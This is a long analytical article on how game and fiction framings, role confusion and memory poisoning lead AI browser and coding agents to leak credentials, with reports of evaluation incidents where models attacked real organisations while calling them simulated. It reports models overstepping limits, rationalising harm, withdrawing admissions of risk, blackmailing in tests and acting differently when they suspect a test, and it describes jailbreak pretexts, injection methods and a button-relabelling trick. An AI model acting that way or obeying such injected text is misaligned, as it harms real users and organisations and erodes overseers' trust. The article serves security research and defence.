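Telling the agent that the task involved finding hidden things made a big difference, while telling it that its actions had no lasting effect made no detectable difference. Mouzouni concludes that the agent reinterpreted the task to include looking in hidden places, rather than overriding its rules. When it was instead told to list every file on the system, it came across the hidden files and left them alone, which supports this interpretation.

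This bears on the usual explanation of BioShocking, which is that the game made theft seem unreal. Mouzouni's results suggest that the goal may matter more than the unreality. On LayerX's page, copying the text was how to win, and a puzzle with no dystopian city or false sums might have worked as well. (Whether an agent believes such a fiction is a separate matter.)

In another version of the experiment, the shortcut was a secret key stored in the computer's environment variables, settings that programs can read and where developers often keep passwords. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to get the key in 12% of baseline runs, which had no game, 68% of puzzle runs and 80% of capture-the-flag runs.

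The results varied widely between models. With the puzzle sentence, DeepSeek-V3 tried the shortcut in 20% of runs and GPT-5-mini in 8–10%. GPT-4.1 never tried it in 1,850 runs across all 37 conditions. Newer models may also be more resistant, since the average rate fell from 9.2% to zero across four OpenAI models released over eleven months.

The experiment is limited as evidence about AI browsers for two reasons. Mouzouni put the game in the developer's standing instructions, which an agent has good reason to trust, whereas a hostile web page has no such authority. He also counted a run if any command or file the agent used contained a word such as "override" or "bypass", so some of the counted agents may only have looked at the shortcut.

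In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) put the attacker's text in the result of a tool call, where a web page's text would be. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and faced 20 scenarios such as checking a calendar or reading a file. A neutral instruction to send data to the attacker worked in 5 of the 20, and an urgent, official-sounding one worked in 12. An instruction that assigned the agent a new role, in which its duty was to pass on data, worked in 15.

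Rashidi reports that none of these differences was statistically significant, but the tests compared each wording only with the official-sounding one. The same kind of test comparing 15 out of 20 with 5 out of 20 gives a p-value of about 0.004, so a gap that large would be unlikely if the wording made no difference. Neither version told a story, and it's less clear that the role caused the gap, because the role version also made the action compulsory, while the neutral one only added it as a note.

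Rashidi also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, which never followed the injected instruction, partly because it used its tools sparingly and often didn't reach the injected text. Rashidi tried only the official-sounding wording on it, so the result doesn't show how it would respond to a role or a game.

*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) reports a more discouraging result for attackers. It used an automated research loop to invent attacks on agents and record which ideas failed. Against an agent running Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the loop recorded "no effect" for hiding a request inside a story or a genre and for assigning the agent a new persona. The loop also recorded "no effect" when an attack worked for a reason other than the proposed one, so the agent may have complied in some of these tests, but not because of the framing, in the loop's assessment.

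### What attackers pretend

The best-documented pretexts in real attacks are lies about who is asking and why. In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group described a user with links to China who asked Gemini for help exploiting a compromised system. Gemini refused. The user then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, received help and kept using the same excuse.

Anthropic reported a larger case that month. A group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent.

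Like the BioShocking game, both pretexts make a forbidden act part of an acceptable task, and the contest is also a kind of game. But neither involves an invented world. Capture-the-flag contests and security tests exist, and the requests would have been reasonable if the claims had been true. The attacker was also the user in both cases. These were jailbreaks without indirect prompt injection, so they show that a false frame can help real attackers but not that anyone has put one on a web page.

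### Injections on live websites

Several teams have searched the web for injections aimed at AI systems. In *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, classed 85.2% of the jailbreak methods it found as social engineering. The figure describes how attackers wrote their injections, not how often they worked, and most may have failed. The most elaborate example targeted an ad-checking system, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a working one.

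The 85.2% figure also doesn't show how common fiction is, because Unit 42 gives no separate figure for role-play. Its category combines role-play with false claims of authority, urgent language and requests posing as compliance work. It also includes a page that told AI systems to ignore their instructions and print the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 describes twelve cases in detail, and none is a story or a game. The closest is a page that presented buying running shoes as a test the agent had to pass.

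Another survey, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two specialised search engines and confirmed about 15,300 injections. About 99% directly told the model to drop its task and do something else, and 43% contained jailbreak-style language. The most common type told the model to return random numbers. Another common type asked it to tell a story, but the story was the intended output and not a disguise for another request.

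Many of these injections came from website owners who wanted to confuse or detect automated visitors rather than steal from anyone. The injections rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the injections at most 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. The models only had to summarise, so the trials don't show what an agent with access to someone's accounts would do.

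The more criminal examples rely on impersonation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, that posed as software documentation and as a cryptocurrency service. The magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that another security company, Forcepoint, found ten injections with aims that included fraud, destroying data and stealing API keys, the passwords that programs use to identify themselves. API keys are close to what LayerX's game was designed to steal, so real attackers have a motive for that kind of theft even when they don't use a game.

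Fiction proper barely appears in these accounts, which may be partly due to the search methods. Khodayari and colleagues looked for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of known injections, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, which helps explain why 99% of their finds were direct orders. A puzzle page that sets out its rules and asks for a code could contain none of those phrases. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* explains that Google's survey drew on two to three billion crawled pages a month, but left out social media and concentrated on static sites such as blogs and forums. A search of stored pages could easily miss a game that sends an agent to a second address after a few correct moves, because the page that holds the secret is behind the victim's own login.

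## Why the agent obeys the page, and why this is not an ordinary bug

A web page can gain the user's authority over an agent because the model mistakes the page's text for the user's words, or because the user asked the agent to follow the page's directions, as in LayerX's game. Researchers have measured the first cause in some detail. They know much less about the second, although it probably explains more of what happened in the BioShocking test.

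### Text that sounds like the user

The labels around each piece of a model's input are supposed to show who wrote it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models infer the author mostly from how the text sounds. They call the resulting mistakes role confusion.

To test this, Ye and colleagues used probes to look inside the models. As a model processes a token, it computes a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. A probe is a simple classifier that reads those numbers and estimates some property of the text, in this case who wrote it. In ordinary conversations, users' messages carry the user label and also sound like users, so a probe trained on them could have learned to detect either the label or the style. The researchers instead put each passage of web text inside five labels in turn, marking it as the developer's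 instructions, a user's message, the model's private reasoning, its reply or a tool result. Because the words stayed the same, the probe could learn only what the label changed inside the model.

Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to 200 real conversations, relabelling the users' messages as tool results, which is how a web page's text reaches an agent. For each token, a probe estimates the probability that the model represents it as the user's text, which the paper calls "Userness". Userness stayed between 76% and 88% across the four models they probed. It would have dropped to about zero if the label had determined how the models represented the messages. The estimated probability that the models represented the messages as tool text never exceeded 20%.

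Ye and colleagues also tested whether Userness affects what agents do. They had an agent summarise web pages that each contained the same command to send a private file to an outside server. They wrapped the command in 212 templates, some of which stated that the user had written it, while others named another source or changed the formatting. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Templates that named the user as the author made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. Falsely stating in plain words that the user wrote the command seems to have affected the model much as a real user label does.

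A sentence naming the user might also increase compliance for some reason unrelated to the probe's Userness score. Ye and colleagues partly address this, because higher Userness predicted success even among the templates that named the user. They also devised an attack in which outside text imitates the model's own reasoning. Rewording that text to remove the style but keep the argument cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that style itself has an effect.

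The probes need access to a model's internal numbers, so Ye and colleagues could use them only on open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The models behind commercial AI browsers may differ. Such probes could also miss a record of the true source if the model stores it in another form.

Role confusion also doesn't make every injection work. In another of the paper's tests, a plain injected command succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one of the models. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the models having memorised common attacks from training, without keeping track of who wrote what. If they are right, a fairly unfamiliar attack, such as a puzzle about a dystopian city, should succeed more often than a familiar one.

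### Authority the user hands over

The user had asked the agent to win the game on LayerX's page, so the attacker didn't need to disguise the page's text as instructions from the user. Even an agent that correctly recognized that someone else had written all of the text would have been right to follow the game's rules.

This is a problem of delegated authority. A user who asks the agent to follow a page gives some authority to whoever wrote it, and the agent has to work out how much. A request to win a game covers typing answers into it but not opening the user's work accounts. LayerX makes the same point in its advice to vendors: "winning a game is no reason to access authenticated repositories". Most people would see this immediately, but it is hard to turn into a rule.

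Suppose a user asks an agent to open an account with a ticket seller, which emails the user a code and displays a box for it. The agent opens the user's mailbox, copies the code, returns to the seller's page and pastes it in. The last steps of LayerX's game are almost the same, but they carry out a theft the user would not want. To tell the two cases apart, the agent has to consider what the user was trying to do and what the copied text could unlock.

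The experiments on role confusion don't cover this situation, because their agents only had to summarise. A request to summarise a page gives the page no authority, so an agent that sent the file had clearly gone beyond its task. Role confusion may also have contributed to BioShocking, since a puzzle's directions can sound like a user's commands. But fixing it would not be enough to protect an agent from a rigged game that its user had asked it to play.

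The closest evidence on delegated authority is a small test in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study of AI browsers. They put directions on a web page and asked each agent to "please do what the page instructs". Atlas in agent mode complied. Claude's extension, Comet and Gemini's auto browse refused, with one of them citing security protocols against following instructions in web content.

They ran these tests in late January and early February 2026. LayerX reported to Anthropic on 26 January that Claude's extension had played BioShocking to the end. At about the same time, then, the same product refused to follow a page when its user openly asked it to, yet gave away a credential to win a puzzle. Perhaps the extension reacted to the wording, since "do what the page instructs" resembles a textbook description of prompt injection and "win the game" does not. The comparison is only suggestive, because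 the two teams used different pages and agents vary between runs. A better experiment would use one page and vary only the user's request, asking the agent to summarise the page, follow its instructions or win the game.

### Instructions planted in memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as the user's preferences or decisions about a project. If an attacker gets an instruction into those notes, the agent may read it again long after the user has closed the hostile page. The instruction also loses the label that marked it as web content and can look like something the user wanted the agent to remember.

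In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested this in July on two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both store memory in text files, some of which load automatically when a session starts. The researchers created a working folder for a fictional software engineer and planted an instruction in one of its memory files. They then gave the agent an ordinary task, such as writing a route-finding program or advising on household spending.

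One planted instruction told the agent to add code that reads and prints the user's private SSH key, with a cover story about auditing software licences. Another called for an old version of a software package with known security holes, and a third for recommending a particular credit card. Each figure comes from ten trials:

| Model | Added the code that exposes the key | Installed the unsafe package | Recommended the card |
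|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never added the code that exposed the key, but both usually installed the unsafe package, a step that looked like routine setup. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the model did not recognise the instruction as hostile. In one example, it copied the instruction into the most trusted file in the folder and left the installation to the user.

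A model that refused an instruction did not always delete it. When Gadgil and colleagues ran several sessions in a row, Opus 4.7 refused to expose the key but left the instruction in the file in all ten runs. A weaker model could find it there later, for example if the user switched to a cheaper one after reaching a usage limit. GPT-5.2 deleted the instruction in every run and wrote itself a rule against code that reads secrets.

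The attack could also grow stronger with repetition. Haiku 4.5 added the key-reading code in 60% of first sessions and 100% of second ones. Gadgil and colleagues think the code from the first session made the same code look normal in the second, much as accepting a false sum may make the next odd answer easier. With only ten trials, though, these rates are rough. Haiku's first-session rate was 80% in one batch and 60% in another under the same conditions.

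Gadgil and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already got the instruction into the agent's memory file. In early attempts, they found it hard to make the agents overwrite their memory files with hostile outside content. An attacker might do better by publishing a ready-made instruction file for others to copy, since programmers often share them. For these coding agents, a hostile web page seems unlikely to plant an instruction in memory, but one that gets there some other way can do real damage.

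Other kinds of memory may be easier to reach. *InjecMEM* (2026) reports that a single interaction could plant a memory that steered an agent's later answers towards an output the attacker chose. The tests used harmless outputs, so they showed control over answers but not data theft.

Some AI browsers build memory from the pages people discuss with them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet which animals a fictional Alice liked, and it listed animals from several of their test pages. A hostile page could have added a false entry to that list without giving the agent any instruction. In a more serious version they describe, a fake bank page leaves a false telephone number in memory, and the agent later gives it to the user as the bank's own. They showed that the conditions for such an attack existed but did not carry out the attack.

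In an article from the University of Washington, Roesner suggested that agents mix up information from different sites because they revise and compress their memories. An agent might ignore an instruction when it first reads the page but follow it later, once its memory no longer shows where the instruction came from. LayerX proposed that memory poisoning could draw an agent into its game without the user's help. None of these studies planted a game, so this method remains untested.

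### Why SQL injection was easier to fix

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, which has a reliable fix. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by name, and a careless programmer builds the database command by pasting whatever the visitor types into a line of SQL, the language the database runs. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command and perhaps get every customer's record.

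Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database treats the text as a value to look up, even if it looks like SQL.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the centre, warns against expecting a similar fix for language models. Parameterised queries fixed SQL injection by keeping instructions separate from data, but a language model takes in both as one sequence of tokens. Labels and training make attacks harder, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely.

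David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that lets someone without them use them. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out. He argues that a language model can't make that check reliably, so developers should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage.

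One rule he recommends, which came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent under this rule could not have opened the victim's repository after reading LayerX's page, because the page's author had no right to open it. The rule works whether the agent has mistaken the page's text for the user's instructions or is following the page at the user's request. It would also block useful tasks, such as fetching the ticket seller's code from the user's mailbox.

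Ye and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They treat role confusion as a fault in how current models represent text, and they leave open whether different designs or training could create a reliable boundary between roles. With such a boundary, a developer could rely on the model to distinguish a web page's text from its user's instructions. The agent would still have to decide which instructions on the page the user had asked it to follow.

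### ClaudeBleed and Tainted Memories

LayerX has also reported attacks on AI products that depend on flaws in ordinary code. One such flaw, ClaudeBleed, let any browser extension send instructions to Claude's extension. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) calls it a "fake remote control" problem.

Claude's extension accepted messages from claude.ai, Anthropic's website. It checked which site a message came from but not which program on that site had sent it. Chrome lets extensions run scripts inside web pages, so a rogue extension could run one on claude.ai and send messages that passed the check. Claude then acted on them as if they had come from its user. This resembles role confusion, but here an engineer could identify and replace the faulty check. LayerX suggested accepting messages only from trusted extensions, or requiring a signed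 token that a rogue script could not forge.

Even so, LayerX judged Anthropic's repair partial. Anthropic had said it would remove the code that received the messages, but the release of 6 May 2026 kept that code and added approval steps. LayerX got around them by switching the extension to a mode in which it acted without asking. With a code flaw, outsiders can work out what a full repair would require and check whether the vendor has made it.

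LayerX's demonstration also exploited the model. Claude consistently refused some actions, such as sharing an organisation's Google Drive files with outsiders. LayerX's script changed the text on the page so that the "Share" button read "Request feedback", then told Claude to click it, which it did. Closing the message channel would stop a rogue extension from giving the order, but a page with misleading buttons could still deceive a model that relies on the page's wording.

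The facts are less clear in "Tainted Memories", a report LayerX published in October 2025. It describes an attack that begins when a user signed in to ChatGPT follows a link to a hostile page. The page makes the browser send ChatGPT a request with the user's cookie attached. According to LayerX, the request writes hidden instructions into ChatGPT's memory, where they can affect later conversations on any device. In LayerX's example, ChatGPT later added code to a user's program, and that code fetched more code from the attacker's server.

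Security engineers call this kind of forged request cross-site request forgery. It is an old problem, and websites commonly prevent it by requiring each sensitive request to include a secret value that another site can't read. If LayerX was right, OpenAI had left out a standard protection and could add it.

OpenAI disputed the report, and a spokesperson told the trade publication CSO Online that the company could not reproduce the attack, did not believe Atlas was vulnerable to it and had seen no sign of real attempts. LayerX had withheld the technical details so that criminals could not copy the attack, but this also kept outside researchers from checking it, so it is best treated as unconfirmed. LayerX also reported a test in which Atlas let through 97 of 103 phishing pages and other web attacks. That could make it easier to lure a user to a hostile page, but it is not evidence that the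 forged request worked.

### Whether such failures count as vulnerabilities

According to LayerX, quoted by SecurityWeek, BioShocking works because an agent convinced it is playing a game applies the game's logic to whatever it does. Unlike ClaudeBleed, BioShocking has no faulty check that an engineer could find in a line of code, and vendors disagree about how to handle reports of this kind.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that several AI browsers could carry data between sites if a prompt injection succeeded, and they told all seven vendors more than 60 days before publishing. The replies varied. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. Anthropic and the makers of Firefox did not reply. Perplexity had not replied when the paper was published, but the university's later article lists it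 as having declined the report too.

(Roesner and Kohlbrenner's project page puts Firefox among the vendors that declined and also among those that had not replied. The paper and the university's article both record no reply, so the first mention is probably a slip.)

OpenAI's position is defensible. Roesner and Kohlbrenner deliberately used simple instructions and did not try to develop an injection that would get past a well-defended agent. A vendor needs an attack it can reproduce to tell whether a fix has worked. OpenAI also seems to have responded differently to a working attack, since LayerX lists BioShocking as fixed in Atlas. People install these products for their access to logged-in accounts, so that access alone can hardly be a bug.

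Roesner and Kohlbrenner answer that the browser's own code used to keep sites apart, but in several AI browsers that separation is now only as strong as the model's resistance to injection. Researchers regularly find new injections that work. On this view, a vendor should restore the missing barrier without waiting for someone to demonstrate a perfect attack.

The security firm Trail of Bits also treats these failures as vulnerabilities. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) traces them to poor separation between the agent and the rest of the browser, and recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. The affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the vendor agree on when and how to publish. Trail of Bits therefore left out the products' names, so readers can't tell whether their own browser is affected.

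When Zenity Labs reported its attacks on five AI browsers, some vendors issued fixes and others argued that the behaviour was intended, according to CTech. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury partly agrees with the second group. *PleaseFix* (Bargury, 2026) calls the weaknesses "design choices, not vulnerabilities", but it also accuses vendors of knowingly dismantling decades of browser security.

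A vendor can still change a weakness that it describes as a design choice. Zenity exploited a tool in Claude's extension that runs code on any open page, and Anthropic could restrict or remove that tool. A vendor could also stop an agent from opening a GitHub account during a game. Neither change would stop the model from accepting the game's rules, and a vendor that closes a report as intended behaviour may not be making either change.

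## Does the agent believe it is in a game?

According to LayerX, BioShocking worked because the agents believed everything around them was fictional and so dropped rules that apply to real accounts. Another possible explanation for the theft is that the game gave the agents a goal and an excuse, in which case they would have copied the credentials whether or not they believed GitHub was part of the game.

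It is hard to say what an AI agent believes, because it may write that an account is fake without this affecting its next command. A workable definition is that an agent believes an account is fake if persuading it otherwise would change what it does. Under this definition, the explanations predict different behavior from an agent that learns halfway through the game that the account is real. The table includes a third explanation, in which the agent knows the account is real but thinks the user's request to win permits it to use the account.

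| Why the agent hands over the credentials | If it learns that the account is real | If it learns that the user has not allowed it to use the account |
|---|---|---|
| False belief: it takes the account for part of the fiction | It stops | It may carry on, since the ban seems to concern some other, real account |
| Rationalisation: the goal drives it and the game is an excuse | It carries on, perhaps with a new excuse | It may carry on, though a flat ban is harder to explain away |
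| Mistaken permission: it thinks the request covers the account | It carries on | It stops |

An agent that writes "this is only a game" just before a theft may falsely believe it, or may be rationalising the theft. To tell which, researchers have to change what the agent knows and see whether its actions change too. The closest experiments to this came after a series of accidents in 2026, in which agents attacked real organisations that they described as part of an exercise.

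### Anthropic's first explanation

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each test was a capture-the-flag contest against a fictional target. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left internet access on.

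One incident involved Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to approved organisations. It published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems ran it. Early in the run, the model wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then talked itself into the view that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. (It was 2026.)

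Of the other two models, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but continued the attack. The other, an unreleased research model and the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

At that point Anthropic's explanation was much like LayerX's. Anthropic wrote that Claude had acted on a false belief, which was arguably reasonable given the instructions, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

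### What changed in September

Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation in September, after a longer investigation concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning had been biased towards calling the internet simulated. It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. By then it had found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the outputs that the original had received during the run, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's written reasoning had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of cases, described it as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in 27%.

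This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. Anthropic asked the fresh copies outright whether each output looked real, whereas for the original run it counted only what the model volunteered. The fresh copies also lacked the instruction saying that there was no internet access, which is a fairly good reason to doubt that a website is real. (The 1% rests on three cases. The run had about 1,880 actions, so Anthropic presumably worked out the percentage from a smaller set.)

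The instruction can't explain how the model's answers changed during the run, though. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the package, the model acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. This fell to around 15% some 180 actions later and to near zero when it published the package. Over that time, the instructions stayed the same and the evidence that the internet was real grew, but the model had also gone further with its plan.

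Anthropic then replayed the run from two early points, editing the latest output to make the surroundings look more real or more fake. When the model was about to commit to its plan, signs of a real system led it to say the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. The share of replays in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. In one, it wrote that this looked like the real library or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

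That result is evidence against the simplest version of the false-belief explanation, but another set of replays suggests that belief does make a difference. Anthropic added one line to the output, saying that the machine at the other end was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

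The model may have thought a simulation was more likely until the flat statement ruled it out. Or it may have used any remaining doubt as an excuse until the statement removed that doubt. Both readings fit the numbers, and either way the model was reckless, because a substantial chance of attacking real people should have stopped it.

The model's answers to follow-up questions make the second reading a little more likely. When the model admitted some chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found occasional signs that it registered the systems as real while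 writing that they were simulated, but considers those results inconclusive on their own.

### The research model that stopped

The research model seemed to be the strongest evidence for the false-belief account. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It then attacked other organisations' systems, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

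Anthropic replayed the run from that moment and found that the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the good outcome in the original run was partly luck. But the model's belief about whether the situation was real still seems to have mattered. The model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always stopped when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the situation was real.

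So this model did act on the conclusion that its target was real, but it rarely concluded this without help. Pressure to finish the task may partly explain why. In another replay, Anthropic told the model that it could abandon the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up every time, within four turns of finding that its original target was offline. BioShocking's page put agents under a milder version of this pressure, since an agent that declined the last step could not win.

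### An agent that knew the target was real

Claude Opus 4.7 fits the third explanation in the table. When Anthropic asked it during the attack whether the target was a real company, it said yes 89% of the time. It also said it had authorisation 75% of the time, usually assuming the company had an arrangement with the contest organisers.

Anthropic tested both points by replaying the run. A registration record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, and the model still acted against the company's site in about two-thirds of replays. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read from the site. A firmer note in the user's turn, stating that access was prohibited, reduced it to zero.

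This may be closer to BioShocking than the case of Mythos 5. An agent that has just followed a link to GitHub has little reason to think GitHub is imaginary, but it could easily suppose that the puzzle's author put the text there for players to find. If so, telling it that the account is real would not help much. It would need to know that the account belongs to the user and is not part of the puzzle.

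### The British replays

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, the model took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm.

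The model's written reasoning was inconsistent about what was real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model as thinking GitHub was more likely "genuinely real", yet the model treated the developers there as part of the exercise. An agent can evidently accept that a website is real and still treat the people or files on it as fictional. In August the institute said it could not yet tell how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

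The institute published its replays in October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and removed wording that described the maintainer as a "persona". They then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the internet was real. Another model simulated all the results of the agent's actions, so nothing reached the outside world.

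After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when the researchers simply let it continue, it attacked or prepared to attack in all 25 replays, even with all 16 clarifications. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25.

Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 all frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said attacking would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The gap depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

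Mythos 5 also started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's separate replays of the British incident, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

One flat statement stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays, but 16 clarifications failed in the British institute's. The position of the information may explain much of this difference. Anthropic put its statement in the output the model had just received, while the institute put its clarifications in a long summary and then let the agent work for up to 50 turns. Anthropic found a similar effect with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The reminder stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

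The arguments the models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated are perhaps the best evidence of rationalisation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they considered clearly invalid, and all of them supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects contain one. In 17%, it reasoned that a proper contest would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer could not be one. This is circular, because it assumes the attack was part of the contest. An agent on a puzzle page may make the same mistake by reasoning that a fair puzzle would never ask for a real password, so the password it asks for must be fake.

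The agents often offered no argument. Depending on the model, Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about real-world harm in 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack. In the other runs, the model may not have considered such harm. This explanation requires neither false belief nor rationalisation, and it would also fit LayerX's report that the six agents copied the credentials without hesitation.

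### Suspecting a test

A model that thinks its surroundings are artificial does not always behave worse. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models would resort to blackmail inside a fictional company. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it said the situation was real than when it said it was in a test, which is the opposite of the pattern LayerX describes.

The likely reason is that "this is artificial" can mean two things. A model that suspects someone is examining its conduct has a reason to behave well, but one that thinks the people and accounts are props may conclude that nobody can get hurt.

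The British institute's wider evaluation placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, and it mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in only 2%. The newer Claude models suspected such a test much more often and tried to deliver the code in at most 1% of runs. Their lower rates may reflect better training or better detection of tests, and the institute could not tell which. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, wrote in 89% of runs that its results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver the code in 32%.

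Anthropic found a similar pattern in 150 simulated runs of its own. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of them, and in each of those it had correctly described either the whole environment or the people in it as fake.

These are all correlations between what a model wrote and what it did. Whatever led a model to write that it was in a test may also have changed its behaviour separately, and a model strongly inclined to finish a task may write that everything is fake because it is about to do harm. The replays are stronger evidence because the researchers changed the information available to the model.

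### How far this applies to a browser

No outsider planted the false frame in any of these incidents. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation, and a model has much better reason to trust its operator than a puzzle page. In the British case, the model largely came up with the idea that the maintainer was staged. A hostile page might therefore have a weaker effect.

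The tasks were also hacking exercises, in which the assignment is to break into something, whereas a user who asks an AI browser for help with a puzzle has not asked it to attack anyone. The testers had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Anthropic thinks the misbehaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and says the filters on its general-release models would have blocked its three main incidents. But those filters screen for hacking, and copying a line of text from one page to another doesn't much resemble hacking.

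The agents in Anthropic's incidents had also worked for between 10 and 34 hours, which gave them plenty of time to become committed to a plan, whereas BioShocking took only a few moves. If commitment to a plan explains much of Mythos 5's behaviour, it would explain less of what happened in LayerX's test.

A controlled experiment on browser agents could settle the question more directly. Researchers would sign the agent in to dummy accounts on working copies of a mail service and a code-hosting site, all on a closed network. Working copies would be better than results made up by another model, since some agents notice the results are fake. GPT-6 Astra noticed often enough that the institute left it out of its main replays.

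Each run would end with the same request to copy a secret into a form, as part of either a game or a plain task. The user would say that the account was real and in use, say that it was a practice account, forbid the agent to use it, or say nothing about it. If the agent steals the secret because it falsely believes it is in a game, telling it during the game that the account is real should lower the theft rate to that of the plain task. Calling the account a practice account should also raise the rate without any game. There is some reason to doubt the second prediction, because Mouzouni's coding agent took the forbidden shortcut no more often when told that it was in a sandbox or that nothing it did would last.

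The researchers should place the user's statement at the start in half of the runs and just before the secret appears in the other half, because the effect of Anthropic's reminder faded within three turns. They should ask a separate copy of the agent any questions about what is real, so that the questions can't influence the run they are measuring.

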